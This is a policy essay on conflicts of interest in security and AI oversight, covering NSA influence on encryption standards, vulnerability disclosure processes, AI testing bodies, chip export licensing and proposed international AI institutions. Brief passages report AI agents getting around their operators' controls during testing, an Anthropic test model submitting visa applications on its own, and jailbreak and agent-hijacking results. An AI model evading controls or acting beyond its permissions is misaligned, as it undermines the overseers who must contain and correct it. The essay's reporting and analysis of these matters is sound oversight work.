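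In September 2013, newspapers reported on leaked documents describing an NSA program to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG, and FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reports that NIST withdrew its support for the method in April 2014.

### What the evidence establishes

NIST's own account establishes that the NSA supplied the method and that NIST knew about the possible trapdoor but deferred to the NSA anyway. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the review, called a deliberate trapdoor "highly likely." He noted that the NSA had opposed fixing the poor randomness, and that the obvious fix, discarding more of the output, would also have closed the trapdoor. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the NSA kept the secret number d, but there is no public proof that it did or that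 it used the number to read anyone's messages.

The President's Review Group seemed to take a more favorable view, saying it knew of no government-created flaw in widely available commercial software that exposed users to criminals or foreign governments. That wording does not rule out a trapdoor that only the NSA could open. Felten rejected that defense because every suspected trapdoor in NIST's standards would also have made users less safe from others. For example, a dishonest employee at a software company could substitute his own points in this method.

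In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced the constant Q in Juniper's version of the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which probably let the intruder read traffic that the firewalls should have protected.

The Visiting Committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. It also asked NIST to seek changes to the consultation requirement if it became an obstacle. NIST said it would start naming the NSA's contributions in each standard, which it had not always done. The review was limited because the NSA had to clear its correspondence with NIST before the experts could see it, and the NSA sent nobody to their main meeting.

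NIST had the formal separation that reformers usually ask for but lacked the expertise to make use of it. Any civilian body that depends on intelligence agencies for technical advice, including one that tests artificial intelligence, can have the same problem.

### Splitting the missions or merging them

In December 2013 the President's Review Group recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a new agency. The group worried that staff who had found a way into a system would be reluctant to let anyone repair it. It also thought senior managers notice a successful break-in more than steady defensive work, which is another instance of the multitask problem. Its third reason was that outside experts no longer trusted the NSA's commitment to defense.

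The group accepted that people learn to defend systems by attacking them, but thought the two agencies could still share what they learned. The new agency would have stayed in the Defense Department, partly because the group expected Congress to resist moving it to Homeland Security. The defense secretary would therefore still have overseen both missions, though someone outside the NSA would have represented the defenders.

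The NSA did nearly the opposite in February 2016, when it announced a reorganization called NSA21 that put most of the defensive staff and the intelligence collectors in one Directorate of Operations (NSA, 2016). The agency's director, Michael Rogers, had complained of "walls of granite" between the two sides, according to Fortune (2016).

In CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*, Chris Inglis, a former deputy director, argued for the merger, saying that attackers and defenders now worked on "only one global network," so each should benefit from the other's discoveries. He also thought the merger would make the intelligence side answerable for defense. But he agreed that a larger unit could overwhelm a smaller one, and the historian Matthew Aid put the intelligence directorate at about twice the size of the defensive one.

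Inglis had a good argument for sharing knowledge, but sharing doesn't require the same manager to decide whether to report a flaw or exploit it. Making that manager responsible for defense helps only if superiors can tell when defense has suffered, which is hard because an unreported flaw leaves little evidence.

The NSA partly reversed course in 2019, when it created a Cybersecurity Directorate. The following January, it announced that it had reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft. Reporting the flaw benefited users, but one disclosure isn't enough to determine which structure works better. There are no public figures on how many flaws the agency found and reported under each.

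### The US equities process

The White House used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a security flaw, but kept most of the rules secret until November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked the rules' release to concern over lost American hacking tools that attackers had since used.

The NSA had reportedly used one hacking tool, which exploited a Windows flaw, for more than five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. A month later, the tool helped the WannaCry attack spread around the world and disrupt British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many victims had not installed it. Earlier disclosure of the flaw would have given them more time to do so.

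Even without a leak, keeping a flaw secret becomes riskier over time. If outsiders have a 10 percent chance of finding it each year, the chance that someone finds it within five years is about 41 percent.

The 2017 charter sets out the following steps.

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
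2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If any object, experts from both sides meet within seven business days to seek agreement.
4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides by consensus or, if necessary, by majority vote.
5. An agency that disputes the result can take the matter to the National Security Council.
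6. After a decision to disclose, the government tries to tell the product's maker within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must reconsider every year until the flaw becomes public or stops being a danger.

The board includes the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, along with the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Commerce and the Treasury can represent businesses that a flaw might harm. Justice, which includes the FBI, and Defense, which includes the NSA's offensive and defensive arms, have interests in both protecting and exploiting computer systems.

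Members consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations, and consider whether the government could get the same information another way. They also consider the effect on American companies and foreign relations if it came out that the government had known about the flaw.

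The charter treats disclosing a flaw as the right choice in the vast majority of cases. The President's Review Group had wanted a stricter rule that let the government use a flaw only briefly, in rare instances, and for high-priority intelligence. The charter does not limit how long the government can withhold a flaw, so the board can renew a decision to withhold it every year.

The most important exception covers agreements with foreign governments and private sellers that may prevent an agency from disclosing a flaw. The FBI had made a similar argument in 2016, after paying for a tool to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. It said it could not submit the flaw the tool used for review because it had not bought the technical details. Agencies may need such an exception to do business with some sellers, but it also rewards them for buying tools they don't fully understand.

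### The British process

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, also has both missions. Its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is part of GCHQ but deals openly with companies and the public. GCHQ published its own equities process in November 2018.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board of ten departments and agencies | Two panels, with the NCSC's chief executive above them |
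| Starting point | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| Main ground for secrecy | Intelligence, police or military value outweighs the risk | "Clear and overriding" national security benefit |
| Outside check | Congress's intelligence committees | Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge |

In Britain, the head of the defensive arm makes the final decision. That person has an obvious reason to want flaws repaired but still belongs to an intelligence agency. The United States involves more outsiders, but the NSA manages the paperwork. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, complained in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that Britain's decision-makers came almost entirely from the intelligence community.

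Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* quotes the NCSC's reply to people who think it should leave GCHQ. The NCSC argues that other intelligence staff would still look for flaws, and that an independent NCSC would probably see fewer of them and have less say in how they were handled. This is a serious objection to separation, although a law could give a separate body the right to see every flaw and vote on how to handle it.

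Britain also has an exception that favors disclosure. According to UKAuthority, flaws that outside researchers report through the NCSC's service for government websites do not go through the equities process. Without this exception, researchers might fear that GCHQ would exploit the flaws they reported.

Lawfare describes how the NCSC told Microsoft about a major flaw. As with the NSA's Windows disclosure, outsiders can see the flaws that an agency discloses but not the ones it keeps secret.

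### Thirty-nine disclosures

The first official US count of disclosed flaws came out in early 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden published ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. It states that the government disclosed 39 flaws to companies or the public in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were from earlier years and had been reconsidered. The number that companies had repaired was listed as "unknown."

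The ten older cases are modest evidence that reconsideration works, since there would be none if the government never reversed its decisions. But users in those cases went without a repair while the government held the information. The lack of information about how many flaws companies repaired is a significant weakness, because disclosing a flaw protects people only if it is then repaired.

The 39 flaws that the U.S. government disclosed in 2023 are little evidence about bias without the number it kept. Thirty-nine would be nearly all of 40 flaws reviewed, but fewer than one in ten of 400. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the classified version for Congress must also give the number of flaws submitted for review and the number that agencies excluded from review.

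In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. Even if that is accurate, the remainder could include the most dangerous flaws, which also tend to be the most useful for spying. The percentage also doesn't show how long the agency used a flaw before disclosing it.

The U.S. government has some reason to hide how many security flaws it retains, since a rival could use a yearly count to judge how American capabilities were changing. The government could reduce that risk by publishing the number after a delay of several years, along with how long it had kept the flaws, without naming any products.

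## AI oversight by states that want to lead in AI

The NSA, which must choose between reporting software flaws and exploiting them, now has a similar conflict over AI. Since June 2026, its director has decided which AI models are capable enough at hacking to qualify for a government review before release. The executive order that created this task also contains a promise to enhance America's "global AI dominance."

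The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China all want to lead in AI, and all have bodies that check it for dangers. These bodies' powers to compel companies vary much more than the governments' aims.

### The June 2026 order

The 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register) gave several agencies 60 days to set up the following process.

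1. The agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber attack and defense.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model."
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

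A developer can decline any part of this process. The order prohibits using it to create a mandatory license, so the review gives the government no power to delay a model, however dangerous it looks in the tests.

According to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order 06.02.2026* (2026), an earlier draft of the order allowed more access, up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. President Trump was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects." The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

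The order therefore moved closer to what companies wanted soon after people from the industry had called the president. This suggests industry influence, but Trump himself did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Industry pressure and the state's own ambition favored the same change, so it is hard to say which caused it. The change does no harm if 30 days is long enough for the tests, which the order does not address.

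The NSA's role raises the problem that the equities process was meant to handle. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could help the agency break into foreign computers, and the agency may get to use it before most defenders do. The order allows agreed limits on how the government uses a model, and it created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute repairs. But the order does not mention the equities process, so it does not settle what happens to a flaw that NSA staff discover while testing a company's model.

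Outsiders cannot check how the agencies have settled this. CBS News reported in September that the White House had finished the framework by early August and kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive."

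Developers may not learn much either, because the government will share its assessments with them only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for responding, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but hiding which models the government reviewed is harder to justify.

### The Super Intelligence Force

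On October 4, four months after the order, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He had just told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes the force's stated purpose, to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence."

Its four leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Each has another job.

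- Jay Clayton, the chair, is the director of national intelligence.
- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, the competition regulator.
- Scott Kupor runs the federal government's personnel office.

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the Force, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," STL.News reports in *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

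On October 15, the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter, which gave it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

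No statute created the Force, so it has no legal power of its own to demand documents or stop a model. Ferguson's commission can demand documents and take companies to court, but he now also helps lead a body meant to keep American AI ahead. And since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss him without giving a legal cause.

Michael is to build a system through which companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents. After learning that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports. That threat works only if the government can learn of incidents without relying on the companies' reports.

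Companies may also worry about reporting to the Pentagon. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian." A developer that reports a failure of its controls to Michael's system would be informing an official whose department buys AI and has punished a company for being too restrictive. American aviation avoids some of this problem by having pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA, which neither licenses nor punishes them.

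### The testing center at the Commerce Department

The government does much of its civilian AI testing at a small center inside NIST, the standards agency that deferred to the NSA over random numbers. The Biden administration founded the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after the September 2026 order on terminology. "CAISI" below refers to the center under any of these names.

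The 2025 change gave CAISI a second aim. In a Commerce Department statement, Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that regulations had been used "under the guise of national security" and said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. The department also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government. Having both aims is an institutional conflict of interest but not strictly a dual mandate, because no law gives CAISI either task. That is also why Lutnick could assign it a new aim with a press release.

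CAISI cannot require a company to hand over a model, so it tests under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partners, OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said the older agreements had been renegotiated to reflect the secretary's directives. A tester that depends on companies' permission has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if its superiors apply no pressure.

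Those superiors also chose its director. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to take the job. The administration pushed him out after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

Burns would have tested his former employer's models, so officials could have sincerely worried about a personal conflict of interest. But he had given up his shares, which is the usual remedy. His successor, Chris Fall, knows that the job offers little protection.

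The rest of NIST is also doing more to promote AI. Its AI consortium, a group of over 280 organizations, was formed to write safety guidelines. In 2026 NIST widened the consortium's work to include fostering the use of American AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had never published records of what the consortium did. In August, NIST joined the Genesis Mission, a White House program to speed up science with AI (NIST, 2026). One of its projects aims to use AI to increase production of civilian and military drones tenfold in two years.

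CAISI has nonetheless continued its safety work. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, and Tom's Hardware judged that its core function, testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, had stayed largely the same. In October it also issued safety guidance, which an agency interested only in promoting AI would have had little reason to do. The guidance, issued with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. One is to confirm that the agents are contained before they resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

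### Auditors whom the companies hire

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four layers of control.

- Internal controls monitor models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other computer systems.
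- An internal team checks that those controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the auditor and the internal team and receives their reports.

The accord is voluntary. It says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time."

On December 3, members of the Force met the companies and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

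| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for implementing internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim for a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

Each company hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before researchers began assigning auditors. The pressure on an auditor could be greater than in Gujarat because there are few clients. If the six companies paid equal fees, an auditor that lost one of them would lose a sixth of the market. Oversight by a board committee would help a little because the managers responsible for a model would not be the only people judging the audit, though directors also want the company to do well.

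Auditors will also start work before the audit standards are settled, because the deadline for hiring them comes a month before the deadline for the standards. The signatories plan to meet regularly to write standards themselves. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

State law may supply part of what is missing. Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in autumn 2026 that create a process to validate AI auditors. A state that validates auditors can exclude incompetent ones, even if companies choose their own from the approved list. It would still need to recheck audits to catch competent auditors who were too lenient.

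### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it tests models with the developers' consent and has no statutory powers. The department is also responsible for making Britain an attractive place for AI companies. In February 2025, it announced the institute's new name and, on the same day, a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services.

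The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it supervises the makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents, test a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these enforcement powers.

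The European Commission's AI Office is part of the department that funds AI research and promotes AI adoption. When the Office opened in 2024, it included units for regulation and compliance, safety, innovation, and robotics. In 2025 the Commission announced plans to raise 20 billion euros for very large AI computing centers. The Office is more like the old AEC than any American AI body is, because one organization both supports companies and can punish them.

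The Act provides one outside check, a scientific panel of independent experts who can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, but the Office doesn't have to act on it. The Act also exempts AI that governments use only for military, defense or national security purposes, which leaves its oversight to the governments themselves.

China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, answers to a Communist Party commission and can keep a service off the market. Since August 2023, when new rules took effect, companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under the rules, the state must give equal weight to development and security. The Cyberspace Administration issued them jointly with six other agencies, including the ministries for industry and for science.

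The April 2023 draft was stricter. It would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, whereas the final rules require them to take effective measures to improve its quality. The final version also exempts systems that a company doesn't offer to the public. The government may have made these changes because it worried about falling behind, or because the draft was unworkable, since nobody can guarantee the accuracy of billions of pages.

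Chinese testing standards also show that a powerful regulator may test mainly for what its superiors fear. A technical standard from 2024 tells companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The first group of these risks is content that violates "core socialist values." Companies then test the model on a random sample of at least 1,000 questions. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable, but a model could meet that threshold and still help someone attack a power grid.

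| Body | Answers to | What its superiors want from AI | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Super Intelligence Force | President and chief of staff | World leadership | Nothing itself, though some members run agencies with legal powers |
| NSA, under the June order | Defense secretary and president | Security, intelligence and "AI dominance" | Nothing from developers |
| US testing center (CAISI) | Commerce secretary | Innovation and exports | Nothing |
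| UK AI Security Institute | Science and technology secretary | Growth and investment | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Competitiveness and adoption | Documents, tests, withdrawal and fines |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Communist Party leadership | Development and political control | Assessment before public release |

### Selling chips and licensing their export

Export controls are a more direct case of a government profiting from what it restricts. The most advanced AI models run on specialized chips, mostly from the American company Nvidia. Companies need a license to sell the best of these chips to China, because the Chinese military could use them. The licenses come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is part of the Commerce Department. So is the International Trade Administration, which helps American companies sell abroad.

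The Bureau is supposed to weigh both interests. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the government to restrict goods that would significantly help another country's military, but only after fully considering the effect on the American economy. The departments of State, Defense and Energy can object to a license, and disputes can go up to the president.

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed the decision in July. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chips sold to China under the new export licenses. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent.

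The legal basis for that payment was weak. The Constitution forbids any "tax or duty" on exports, and the 2018 Act bars fees for license applications. A company that needs a license is not bargaining freely, which would undercut any government claim that the payment was a voluntary agreement. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation implementing the arrangement.

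In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a 25 percent cut. Under the terms that followed in January 2026, the government would collect the money through an import tariff. The chips, mostly made in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States for independent testing before going to China, and Trump placed a 25 percent tariff on them under a 1962 law that allows tariffs for national security. The Bureau would consider each license separately, and a company could send China no more than half as many of the chips as it sold in the United States.

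On paper, a tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, but a court could still ask whether a tariff on goods that enter the country only to leave again is really a tax on exports. A suitable plaintiff might be hard to find, because Nvidia wants the sales and agreed to the price.

Charging for a license does not reduce the danger of the sale. If the H200 would significantly help China's military, it will help just as much after Nvidia has paid, and if it would not, the government had no security reason to restrict it. The government receives $2.5 billion from a $10 billion sale and nothing if it refuses the license.

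The money doesn't go to the Bureau's budget, so the officials who review applications gain little from approving them. The conflict of interest lies with the president and the secretary, who can overrule those officials. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department announced a case against people accused of smuggling H200s and an older chip to China, and a federal prosecutor said that the country controlling such chips would control the future.

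This is good evidence that the government was pursuing inconsistent aims, but not that the payment caused the approval. Trump was also negotiating with China over rare minerals that American industry needed. Lutnick had argued in July 2025 that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Some people who care only about security accept that argument, while others think it understates how much extra computing power would help China now.

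### Findings that reached the public and findings that did not

Evidence that conflicts of interest have changed what AI oversight bodies find is thin, partly because the bodies publish so little.

CAISI's best-known report, a September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, supports the US government's interests. When evaluators used a common trick for evading safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates."

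The result may well be right, since other testers have also found DeepSeek's safeguards weak. Any bias is more likely to be in the choice of what to test and publish. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had asked the center to examine Chinese models, and nobody can tell whether the center would have publicized a comparison that embarrassed American companies.

In 2025, CAISI found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day and disclosed them publicly itself. This is evidence of honest testing, but the findings were easy for the government to accept because the repair helped an American company and didn't require anyone to delay a product.

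Britain's institute has been franker about the industry as a whole. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. It also reported progress, with protections against biological misuse taking ten minutes to break in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The report did not name the models, which probably made it easier to publish while the government was courting their makers.

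NIST provides the clearest case of a withheld finding. In October 2024 it helped organize an exercise in which researchers attacked several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025) reported that NIST never released the resulting report. People involved said it was one of several documents held back for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

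No official is known to have ordered this. If the account is correct, staff acted on a guess about what their next superiors would dislike, which leaves very little for an investigator to find. WIRED separately reported that in 2025 NIST also dropped "AI safety" from the skills it asked of its research partners and added an emphasis on economic competitiveness.

Some official reassurances are also impossible to check. At the December meeting, the Force repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat," CNA reported. The NSA is the government's main expert on breaking codes and may have an interest in how worried the public is. The assessment could still be accurate. Publishing every detail might help criminals, but the government could let a few outside cryptographers read the evidence and say whether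 they agree.

The documented decisions to withhold the report, remove Burns and weaken the June order favored promotion or political loyalty. They concerned what to publish, who runs the tests and how long testing can take. None of these bodies is publicly known to have falsified a result or cleared a model that its own staff considered dangerous, but this is less reassuring because the 40 assessments are not public.

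### Proposals for international bodies

An international body would answer to several governments, so one country's wish to lead would matter less. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four possible kinds of international body. The first would build scientific consensus about risks, and the second would set standards and perhaps monitor whether countries follow them. The third would develop advanced AI jointly and distribute it, and the fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety, with access to large computers and companies' models.

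Later proposals describe the inspection and development models in more detail. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organization certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and members would refuse to trade in AI products with a country that failed certification.

Haydn Belfield (2025) builds on this in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI*. His International AI Agency would check national regulators, and a separate treaty would deny advanced chips to countries without approved regulation. He also proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models together with private companies.

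*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023), proposes a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from doing so.

| Proposal | Who develops | Who inspects | Who is exempt or hard to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues' certification body | Companies, under national rules | The body checks countries, which check companies | Military AI |
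| Belfield's agency and chip treaty | Companies, under national rules | The agency checks national regulators | Countries that can make their own advanced chips |
| Belfield's allied project | The United States, allies and companies | National regulators and, if it exists, the agency | The leading members, if they also dominate the agency |
| MAGIC | The consortium alone | Members enforce the ban on others | The consortium itself |

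MAGIC shares the main strength of the 1946 plan for atomic energy, because any advanced development outside the consortium would be a violation, whatever its purpose. It also shares that plan's weakness, because nobody outside it would have both the knowledge and the authority to check the consortium's work.

Belfield argues that an allied project could be safer and more legitimate than a race between companies or single states. The project might reduce competition among its members, but China would be outside it and could see it as an attempt to win the race. Its supporters could therefore still present every delay for safety as a gain for a rival. Separating the agency he proposes from the project would help only if the agency had members and money that the project's governments did not control.

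### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The comparison with nuclear inspection works best for hardware. Few companies can make advanced chips, the largest data centers use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors can count the chips inside. Belfield's scheme relies on these facts. The comparison is weaker when an inspector wants to know what the chips are doing.

The IAEA can treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a fixed measure because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. But the computing power needed to train an AI model of a given ability keeps falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by a team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, estimated that it had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that only a giant data center can train today would need one sixty-fourth as much computing power in four years. A treaty limit on computing power would have to keep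 falling too, and would cover more and more ordinary computers.

Inspectors can detect uranium theft by measuring how much is missing, but this method doesn't work for AI models because a thief can copy one and leave the original untouched. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that determine how it works, can fit on a portable one-terabyte drive if each parameter takes up one byte.

Inspectors might instead check how companies use their chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests a method with three main steps.

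1. Chips regularly save small records of the model they are training.
2. The developer keeps a full account of the training, including the data and the program.
3. Inspectors take records from a random sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to check that the account matches.

Shavit's method could reveal an undeclared training run without inspectors watching every chip. But the full account of how a model was trained includes the developer's most valuable secrets, and an inspector who understands it could help a rival repeat the work. Shavit would therefore have the checking done on computers that both sides trust, which limits what inspectors can take home, much as managed access does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The method shows how a company trained a model, but someone still has to judge whether the model is dangerous.

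Civil and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Power reactors normally use fuel that is far too weakly enriched for a bomb, so inspectors can allow that fuel and look for material that is enriched enough. But the same AI model can find flaws in a hospital's software for engineers to repair or for an intelligence agency to exploit. An exemption for military AI would therefore be much wider than the nuclear one, because a government could exempt a civilian model from inspection by transferring it to its army.

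The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries help with nuclear power in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Ho and colleagues think access to AI could similarly encourage countries to accept shared rules, but warn that sharing powerful models could spread dangerous abilities. A country that already has its own models would gain less from the bargain, and the United States and China need outside help least. Any inspection agency would depend on both of them for experts, money and access, while each is trying to stay ahead of the other.
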